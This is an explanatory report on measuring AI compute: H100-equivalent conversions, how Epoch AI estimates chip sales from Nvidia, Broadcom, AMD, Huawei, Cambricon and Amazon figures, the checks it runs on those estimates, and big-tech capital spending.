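# How AI compute is measured: what chip sales, spending, data-centre and model data can and cannot show

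## What is AI compute, and what would a complete record of it contain?

AI compute is the computing capacity used to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are data-centre processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium series. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes much of the open data on AI compute.

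That number is an estimate, as is nearly every other total in this field, because no public register records AI chips. The companies that design, buy and rent them publish revenue, spending and occasionally a round total, and researchers estimate the rest from those figures. To judge an estimate, readers need to know which quantity it refers to, because "compute" can mean several things.

### Operations, speed and capacity

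One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second. The difference is like that between distance and speed, but the two are easy to confuse because chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS", which looks like the plural of FLOP.

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model. The same chip can often do both, so a count of chips does not show how much training or inference takes place.

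People use "compute" to mean at least three quantities. The first is installed capacity, the combined speed of all the chips in a company, a country or the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. The second is capacity in use, the part available to one developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval (the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware. The third is the number of operations used for one model, which is an amount of work rather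 than a capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Time connects capacity to work:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips turn into useful operations. A developer running 100,000 H100s at their full 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each would reach Grok 4's total in 29 days, or in 88 days at a utilisation of one third. The same total fits many combinations of chip numbers and run lengths, so working out the size of a cluster from it requires knowing how long the run lasted. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips.

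Capacity figures can also describe either a stock or a flow. The 15 million figure is a stock, which counts everything delivered up to a certain date, while the chips delivered in one quarter are a flow. Epoch AI finds that the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Reports of a "slowdown" usually concern the flow. The stock would still rise every quarter even if deliveries held steady.

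A true stock would also exclude chips that owners have scrapped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly deduct them, because the hardware lasts several years and recent deliveries are much larger than old ones. This simplification is reasonable while deliveries grow this fast, but it would become less accurate if that growth stopped.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing capacity. By late 2025, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but over 66% of the capacity, according to Epoch AI's figures. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, each number is stored in eight bits. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most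 widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

The conversion has one trap, and it sits in the data sheet. Nvidia lists the H100 SXM, the version for large servers, at 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in FP8, an 8-bit format. An asterisk stands beside the number, and the footnote in Nvidia's data sheet reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most training of leading models does without it. Half of 3,958 trillion is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ "dense" operations per second, and this gives the formula:

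H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 teraFLOPS in FP8 for Google's seventh-generation TPU. It has no footnote about sparsity, so we can divide that number directly by the H100's dense figure of 1,979, which gives 2.33 H100e per chip. A full pod, the group of 9,216 chips that Google wires together, comes to about 21,500 H100e. Dividing by Nvidia's headline figure of 3,958 instead would underrate Google's chips by a factor of two.

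Some H100s count as less than one H100e. Nvidia also sold the chip as a plug-in card with a listed speed of 3,026 teraFLOPS, which, after halving, converts to 0.76 H100e.

The choice of number format can also affect a chip's H100e. It makes no difference for the TPU7x, because both it and the H100 run 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed. But Google Cloud lists the preceding generation, Trillium, at 918 teraFLOPS in both 16-bit and FP8, so Trillium counts as 0.93 of an H100 in 16-bit terms and 0.46 in FP8. Epoch AI's rule accepts either FP8 or 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, so the result for a chip like Trillium depends on which of those two figures the analyst uses. H100e measures rated speed, and memory and networking limits keep real output below it.

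### From wafer to use

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into small rectangles called dies. Nearly all designers have TSMC in Taiwan make their dies, but Huawei, which is under US export controls, relies on a separate manufacturing chain. In the next stage, packaging, TSMC joins the dies to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Outsiders track both stages using estimates of TSMC's output and of memory sales, and the inventories on chip designers' balance sheets. Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its share of a wafer about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its memory and packaging about 8 weeks before. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, had used wafers but not yet memory, so they would appear in a count of wafers but not of finished chips.

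Chip sales leave the best evidence, because listed companies report revenue every quarter and an analyst can divide it by price to estimate how many chips were sold. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI uses Broadcom's earnings, because Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which oversees their production. Even sales figures lag behind shipments, though. In autumn 2026 Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but its latest reported quarter, which ended in July, contained no Rubin sales.

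Chips then cross borders, often inside servers, and customs offices record the value of the shipments. The exporting and importing countries should record the same value. But according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but the gap doesn't prove that smuggling occurred.

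Satellite images provide evidence of installation. They show the building under construction and the cooling units around it or on its roof, whose number and size indicate how much heat the equipment inside can give off. Permits list the backup generators. Neither source shows the chips themselves, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner was buying at the time. The chips also need electricity to run. Substations, grid operators' notices of large new customers and thermal images from drones help to date when a site starts up.

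How long all this takes after the sale is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes one quarter in its data-centre work, while the model in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for anything from half a quarter to two quarters. If the world's stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, an accurate count of delivered chips exceeds an equally accurate count of running chips by about 26% when installation takes one quarter, and by 58% when it takes two.

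Owners then rent many of the running chips to tenants. Rental contracts are mostly secret, but the press sometimes reports a developer's yearly cloud bill. An analyst can divide that bill by the hourly price of an H100e and the 8,760 hours in a year to estimate how many H100e the developer rents. The last stage, what the tenant does with the chips, is the least documented, and the evidence comes mainly from the technical reports that developers publish with their models. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, staff at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face examined the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026 and found that the hardware varied widely and was often undisclosed. For example, the press has long reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's own documentation does not mention them.

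### The six facts of a complete record

A complete record would list, for every group of chips, how many there are, how fast they are, where they are, who owns them, who uses them, and for what. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, a well-documented site, shows how much of one entry public evidence can fill in. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Each has a dense 8-bit peak of 1,299 teraFLOP/s, or 0.66 H100e, so the site comes to some 460,000 H100e (Epoch AI's own figure is 470,000). The location is certain, and Amazon supplies the campus. There is strong but not conclusive evidence that the user is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon is widely reported to have built the site for Anthropic, and Epoch AI infers that Anthropic is the only or main tenant. There is no comparable evidence of what the chips are used for, since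 estimates of Anthropic's compute combine research, training and inference. The best evidence on purpose covers whole companies. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, but this does not show how any particular building was used.

Each of the six facts also needs a convention for recording it. Nvidia's GB200, for instance, is a "superchip" that contains two GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 chips in Nvidia's large server racks usually mean 50,000 GPUs. In that case, a reader who took them for superchips would count twice as many GPUs as the site has. Location can also be ambiguous. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based in China, which may put their data centres in other countries.

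### Who collects the data

Company filings come closest to audited evidence. Nvidia reports data-centre revenue each quarter and separates computing from networking, but it gives no consistent breakdown by chip model. Companies write filings for investors, who care about dollars, and converting revenue into a chip count requires a price per chip.

Price data come largely from commercial analysts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and banks such as HSBC estimate what customers pay for chips and servers, and sell the underlying models to clients. The public sees only the estimates that appear in free posts and press reports, without the calculations behind them.

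Official statistics cover trade, investment and electricity, but seldom single out AI chips. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) compiled monthly figures on AI-related imports, but used Epoch AI's data for the large AI clusters in each country, with a warning to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is much older than any of the AI datasets. It ranks machines by a benchmark for scientific computing, which needs precise 64-bit numbers, and it relies on operators to submit their results, which most AI companies do not do. Comparisons with its figures can easily mislead. In April 2025 Google advertised its new TPU pod, at 42.5 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), as more than 24 times as powerful as El Capitan, then first on the list at 1.7 exaflops (insideHPC, *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU*, 2025). Data Center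 Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* notes that El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and Google's is for 8-bit. On a single H100, going from 64-bit to dense 8-bit arithmetic raises the rated peak from 67 to 1,979 teraFLOPS, a nearly thirtyfold difference that is larger than the lead Google claimed.

Epoch AI tries to cover the whole chain, with separate open datasets for components, sales, imports, data centres, owners, users and models, but they are far from complete. It estimates that its data-centre database contained 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total in that calculation is also Epoch AI's estimate, based on chip sales. Other counts are narrower. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's publication, tallies Nvidia GPUs by owner and sorts them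 into deployed, installing and announced.

These producers use one another's data. Epoch AI takes some of its chip prices from SemiAnalysis and HSBC, and the Federal Reserve takes its cluster data from Epoch AI, so two published figures can agree because they share a source. A company's own disclosure of how many chips it has shipped is a better check on a figure than its agreement with another estimate, but such disclosures are rare.

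## How are chip sales turned into an estimate of computing capacity?

Nvidia and Amazon have each disclosed how many of certain AI chips they had delivered, and these two numbers are the best available tests of how analysts count chips. Analysts usually divide a designer's revenue by price, and they do so separately for each chip type because prices and speeds differ:

H100e = sum over all chip types of (revenue × the type's share of revenue ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip)

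Company accounts give at most the revenue, and some designers' accounts don't give even that. Epoch AI can follow the formula closely for Nvidia, but it has to estimate more of the terms for most other designers. For Huawei, it doesn't use revenue and relies instead on other analysts' chip counts.

### The Nvidia model, step by step

The model starts from the "Compute" part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which excludes most of "Networking", the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was about $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $102.3 billion in the year that ended in January 2025. The next three quarters added $111.0 billion. A small part of Compute revenue comes from software and rented cloud capacity, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of it as hardware.

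The split between chip types comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. For the quarter to April 2025, for instance, Nvidia described Blackwell as "nearly 70%" of compute revenue. Nvidia's chips designed for China need a separate share because they are much slower. The H20, a heavily cut-down version of the H100 that complied with US export rules at the time, made up about 13% of revenue from February 2024 to April 2025.

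In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell sales. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, with a middle value of about $37,000. Dividing sales by the middle price gives roughly 297,000 chips (262,000 at the highest price, 333,000 at the lowest). Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the quarter's sales come to about 750,000 H100e.

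Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI's published table spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days. Sixty-five of the 91 days in this quarter fell in 2024, which assigns about 212,000 of the 297,000 chips to that year. The table's median for the last calendar quarter of 2024 is similar, at 201,000. Because sales of this chip were just starting to rise quickly, this method dates some deliveries too early, but it does not affect the running total once the fiscal quarter is over.

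The same table gives a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000 for those chips. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The interval reflects only the uncertainty the analyst included. If the real price lies outside the assumed range, or Nvidia's remarks about its product mix are misleading, the estimate will be wrong even if the interval is narrow.

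### Servers, discounts and product mix

Price is the hardest input to estimate, partly because Nvidia's Compute revenue includes both chips sold alone and complete servers, which also contain processors, power supplies and casing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. If every customer bought servers from Nvidia, dividing revenue by the price of a chip alone would overstate the number of chips by the same percentage.

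Most customers probably don't buy complete servers from Nvidia. According to a 2023 article, servers that Nvidia packaged itself brought in 20% of its data-centre revenue, while firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled the rest. With a 38% premium on Nvidia's own servers, the extra components account for only about 5 or 6% of data-centre revenue. These shares may have changed since, because Nvidia now mostly sells Blackwell as part of larger systems, above all the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Epoch AI does not model the server premium separately but widens its price ranges to allow for it.

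Discounts are just as uncertain. Reported H100 prices vary widely. In March 2024, CNBC cited analysts' estimates of up to $40,000, and that September the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000–23,000. Some reported prices are for the chip and others are for a share of a server, and large cloud companies pay less than small ones. For Blackwell, SemiAnalysis estimates that an NVL72 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, depending on the buyer, while HSBC estimates $2.6 million. Part of the rack price also belongs under networking. Epoch AI concludes that $35,000–40,000 per GPU is reasonable, but extends the range to $33,000–42,000 in what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

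Errors in the product mix affect estimates of capacity more than estimates of chip numbers. Each row below uses a price and a conversion rate from Epoch AI's table to show how many chips and how much computing capacity one billion dollars of revenue represents.

| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 26,000 |
| H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,000 |
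| H100/H200 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 23,000 | 59,000 |

Attributing $1 billion of B200 sales to the H100 overstates the number of chips by 13,000 and understates computing capacity by 28,000 H100e. The risk of this error is greatest while one generation of chips is replacing another. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips such as the B200 came to account for most of the spending.

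Epoch AI also makes some smaller simplifications. It counts the H200 as an H100, although the H200's larger memory probably made it more expensive. It also assumes no sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, so it in effect counts L40 revenue as H100 sales. One analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

### What Nvidia's own count showed

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. His slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two dies in each package separately. Epoch AI, using its model, estimates the same shipments at 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

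The model's total of 6.84 million chips is close to Nvidia's 7 million, but its count is too high for Hopper and too low for Blackwell. Because a Blackwell chip has two and a half times the computing capacity of a Hopper chip, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's when both are converted into H100e. That is still a good result for an outside estimate.

The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it seems, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's disclosure to set its price assumptions. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, according to its changelog, Epoch AI found a bug that had made the code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed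 the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions again, and the total hardly changed. Calibrating the model this way may well make it more accurate, but its agreement with Nvidia's figure is not evidence of that.

Blackwell provides the more independent test, and the model missed by 15%. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for every quarter in Epoch AI's table add up to 2.97 million chips, just below Nvidia's 3 million. The upper end for the total would be lower still unless all the errors went in the same direction. Huang may have rounded up from a number such as 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million chips, which could fall inside the interval for the total. But Epoch AI points out that the head of a listed company would more likely round down.

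A price error could explain the whole gap. At Epoch AI's prices, the Blackwell chips in the model come to about $100 billion. If the same revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be $33,000, not the $39,000 implied by the model. Epoch AI says its prices may be slightly too high, especially if Nvidia sold many of the cheaper Blackwell versions. It also says it may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue.

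### Google: revenue from a supplier, price from a parts list

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so the model starts from the AI chip revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom. That revenue also includes networking products and chips for other customers. Broadcom's managers have said that custom processors make up 65 to 70% of it, which is $8 to 8.5 billion of the $12.2 billion total for fiscal 2024.

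Epoch AI estimates Google's share by subtracting the $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, paid Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion. Meta's payment is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose its dealings with his company. Less information is available for 2025, so Epoch AI attributes about 90% of Broadcom's $13 billion of custom-processor revenue to Google, or about $12 billion.

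The price has to come from a bill of materials, an estimate of what every part costs. It adds up the silicon die, the high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of fast memory beside it), TSMC's packaging, and the power supply, circuit board and testing. Broadcom then adds its profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin of around 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. A chip that costs Broadcom $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and $14,300 at the higher one, so the same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower margin. The evidence for the margin is mainly Tan's remarks to investors and an estimate of 55% from the bank UBS. Epoch AI's assumed margin gives a price of $12,000 for the v7, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

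Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs of each generation it buys, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with people who know the production line. In January 2026, feedback from those people led Epoch AI to assume that Google moved faster from one generation to the next and that Broadcom's margin was slightly lower. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing capacity by 36%, without any new figures from Broadcom or Google.

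The choice of 8-bit format, which affects the v6e (or Trillium), matters about as much. Epoch AI's dataset counts each v6e as 0.93 H100e, based on the chip's 8-bit integer speed, so v6e shipments through early November 2025 add up to 2.1 million H100e. Using Google's listed speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) would halve that total, a difference about as large as all the computing capacity AMD had sold since the start of 2024.

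Broadcom's AI chip revenue has since grown sharply, to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with $21.7 billion forecast for the fourth (Fierce Network, *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, 2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments in the third quarter of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. With four large customers, subtracting one known payment no longer isolates Google's payments, and a mistake in dividing the revenue would count OpenAI's chips as TPUs or the reverse. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third calendar quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e, about twice that of the previous quarter.

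### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD competes with Nvidia in general-purpose AI chips, which it sells under the name Instinct. It reports Instinct revenue together with revenue from ordinary server processors. To estimate the Instinct share, Epoch AI uses AMD's statements that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that sales of its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI interpolates the quarterly shares in between. In the third quarter of 2025, when AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion, Instinct revenue could have been anywhere from $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion.

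AMD's prices also differ between customers. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, while other reports put the price at up to $15,000. Because revenue, price and product mix are all uncertain, some of the intervals are very wide. In Epoch AI's table, the upper end of the interval for the MI325X in the third quarter of 2025 is more than four times the lower end. For Nvidia's B200 in the same quarter, it is less than 1.4 times the lower end.

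There is no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips, so their computing capacity is estimated from published unit counts. For the 910B in 2024, the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 units, SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein both said 450,000, and the Financial Times said 200,000. The estimates for 2025 differ more. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while Bernstein projected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips together, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI uses 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, mainly because it finds SemiAnalysis's work more detailed, and converts them to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

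That interval looks too narrow. Converted at Epoch AI's own rates, Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's numbers both fall below its lower end. Bernstein's come to about 390,000 H100e, and the Commerce Department's to at most 154,000, which assumes every chip was a 910C. Epoch AI cautions in a note to its table against taking the Huawei intervals "too literally", and the disagreement between analysts is probably a better guide to outsiders' uncertainty.

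Cambricon, a much smaller chip designer in Beijing, publishes more than Huawei. Its 2025 annual report states that it sold 117,436 units, including cheap chips for small devices that brought in 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI uses the previous year's figures to derive a price of 471 yuan for each cheap chip, which implies that about 7,200 were sold. It subtracts these from the total and estimates that the remaining 110,232 units were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main data-centre chip. Because so few units are subtracted, even a large error in the price of the cheap chips would change the estimate little.

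Epoch AI estimates 2024 production less directly, by working back from the growth rate in the report to about 25,000 units. It treats all of them as Siyuan 590s, although the production figure covers every product line. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 support the result, as do figures for Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers believe is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This customer accounted for 79% of revenue, and according to other reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of the estimated total.

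The number of chips Cambricon sold is fairly certain, but their capacity isn't, because sources imply different speeds for the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit figure from a press article and counts the chip as 0.26 H100e. A slide from a Cambricon presentation reportedly lists 345 teraFLOPS in 16-bit, and doubling that to get an 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does for Huawei's 910C, would give 0.35 H100e. On either figure, Cambricon's 2025 sales came to less than 40,000 H100e.

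### The Trainium2 correction

Amazon builds its Trainium chips for its own data centres, and it gave no revenue breakdown that could be used to count them. The first estimate, in January 2026, was therefore based on data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimated that two large sites serving Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic's sites accounted for perhaps half of all Trainium2s. The table listed a total of 2.5 million with no uncertainty interval, but a note in the January edition read "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M".

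On 5 February Amazon announced with its quarterly results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and on the earnings call it said "over 1.4 million". "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the number describes early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could make the number about 10% too high or too low. That is too small to explain the 1.8-fold difference between Epoch AI's estimate and Amazon's number, and in March Epoch AI replaced its estimate with Amazon's number.

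Most of the error came from the multiplier, which assumed that the two sites held 50% of all Trainium2s. In a later reconstruction, Epoch AI estimated that the sites had about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be 74% of Amazon's total. Assuming a 50% share therefore inflated the result by about 50%. The original count of 1.3 million chips at the sites may also have been roughly 25% too high. The reconstruction used wider and better-supported ranges for the shares, but its central estimate of the total was still 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval.

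The data-centre evidence did provide a minimum, since Amazon had to own at least the chips at those sites. Estimating the total also required knowing how many chips were elsewhere, and outsiders had hardly any evidence about that. A forecast based on manufacturing capacity turned out closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity that TSMC had set aside for Amazon to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, which is consistent with a cumulative 1.4 million. One success could be luck, particularly for a forecast made so early.

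The number of older Amazon chips is poorly known. Epoch AI estimates that deliveries of Trainium1 and Inferentia, an earlier line for running models, totalled between 200,000 and 1 million in 2024. When Epoch last described its estimation model, in February 2026, it left out Trainium3, which Amazon began offering widely in December 2025, because there was too little information on volumes.

### Do the parts add up?

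Analysts can also check chip counts against the supply of silicon, memory and packaging, because every chip needs a certain amount of each. Each H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a million of them contain 141 million gigabytes. If an analyst's chip counts required more memory than manufacturers had produced, the counts would have to be wrong.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* does this calculation for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It multiplies the number of each chip by the memory, silicon and packaging that chip needs, allowing for defective dies, and dates the result to when factories used the parts. It then compares the totals with estimates of world supply. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory by value, and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining memory to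 processors. They used only about 12% of the most advanced silicon wafers, which are also made into chips for phones and computers.

Memory and packaging supply therefore put a useful upper limit on how many chips could have been shipped. If the four companies had shipped 20% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, with the same product mix, they would have needed at least 108% of the world's packaging capacity. Wafer supply doesn't provide a useful limit, because there were enough wafers for eight times as many chips.

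The ceiling depends on supply estimates, though, which are also analysts' figures. Designers also hold parts and unsold chips in stock. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD report these inventories in dollars, so converting them into chips requires another assumed cost. Checking only the combined total can also miss errors that offset each other. In January 2026 the dataset overcounted Trainium2s by more than a million and undercounted Blackwells by perhaps 460,000, and adding up the memory for all four companies would have hidden part of both errors.

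### The world total, and what it leaves out

According to Epoch AI, designers had sold AI chips with a total capacity of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, over half of it in that year. The number of chips sold was also about 20 million, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100. Not all of them were running by then. The earlier total of 15 million included Nvidia and Broadcom sales only up to about the end of October.

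The total must be much larger by now. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100e. If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, we can extrapolate that the cumulative total passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down AI chip sales in the last quarter of 2025 by designer. Its figures appear to come from Epoch AI's dataset, since its Huawei figure matches the dataset's to the nearest thousand.

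| Designer | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share of the cumulative total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 66%. Each designer's share depends on the estimates for all designers. Adding up the rows of the table from late January 2026 gives Nvidia 63%, and replacing the old Trainium2 count with Amazon's raises this to nearly 66% without any change in Nvidia's sales.

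The dataset leaves out several designers, whose chips Epoch AI believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute in total. Epoch AI describes its research on most of them as "relatively limited and shallow". Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Those sales would have added at most 2.5% to the year's capacity, but Intel probably missed its target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Little information exists on Microsoft's Maia chips or on start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova.

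The four largest designers' high use of memory and packaging is consistent with the remainder being small, although that use is calculated from the same chip counts. The remainder may be growing. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first chip in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's published method has no category for that chip.

The dataset also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which some people use to run AI models. Data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, far more than its gaming, professional and automotive chips combined, which are also less suited to large AI workloads. Coverage begins only in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI expects the missing years to matter little because recent sales are so much larger.

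### Comparison with commercial analysts

Few commercial counts are public in a form that allows comparison. Futurum's *Record Sales of $32.6B for Data Center AI Processors and Accelerators* (2025) gives a dollar total for the last quarter of 2024, of which $28.5 billion was for GPUs. The cost estimates in Epoch AI's table for the same quarter add up to $34.8 billion, including $30.2 billion for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Both figures are close to Futurum's, at 6 or 7% higher, but Nvidia's published revenue makes up most of any such total, so two analysts could agree on the dollars and still disagree about how many chips were sold.

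Unit counts are more informative, but the few available give mixed support to Epoch AI's estimates. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, and the four quarters in Epoch AI's table add up to 963,000. Epoch AI set its H20 price partly from the reported revenue of $12 billion, so some of this agreement is to be expected. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. That is at the top of Epoch AI's revised range of 500,000 to 1.3 million. Omdia's public number does not separate the chip types.

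Analysts sell more detailed counts to clients, but only fragments of these are public. For example, SemiAnalysis mentioned Anthropic's demand for at least 1 million TPUs in its newsletter, which Anthropic and Google later confirmed. That was an order for future delivery, so it can't be compared with an estimate of chips already shipped.

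## What do capital spending and cloud revenue show about compute?

Chip designers' revenue comes from their customers' spending, and the largest customers also publish accounts. These accounts report capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Capex covers whole data centres rather than chips alone, and the companies announce their plans for the year in advance. But none of the largest spenders publishes the share that goes to AI, so anyone converting capex into computing capacity has to assume that share.

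Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The annual plans in the table come from the same post. Meta's quarterly figure comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, and the other three companies' quarterly figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

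| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |

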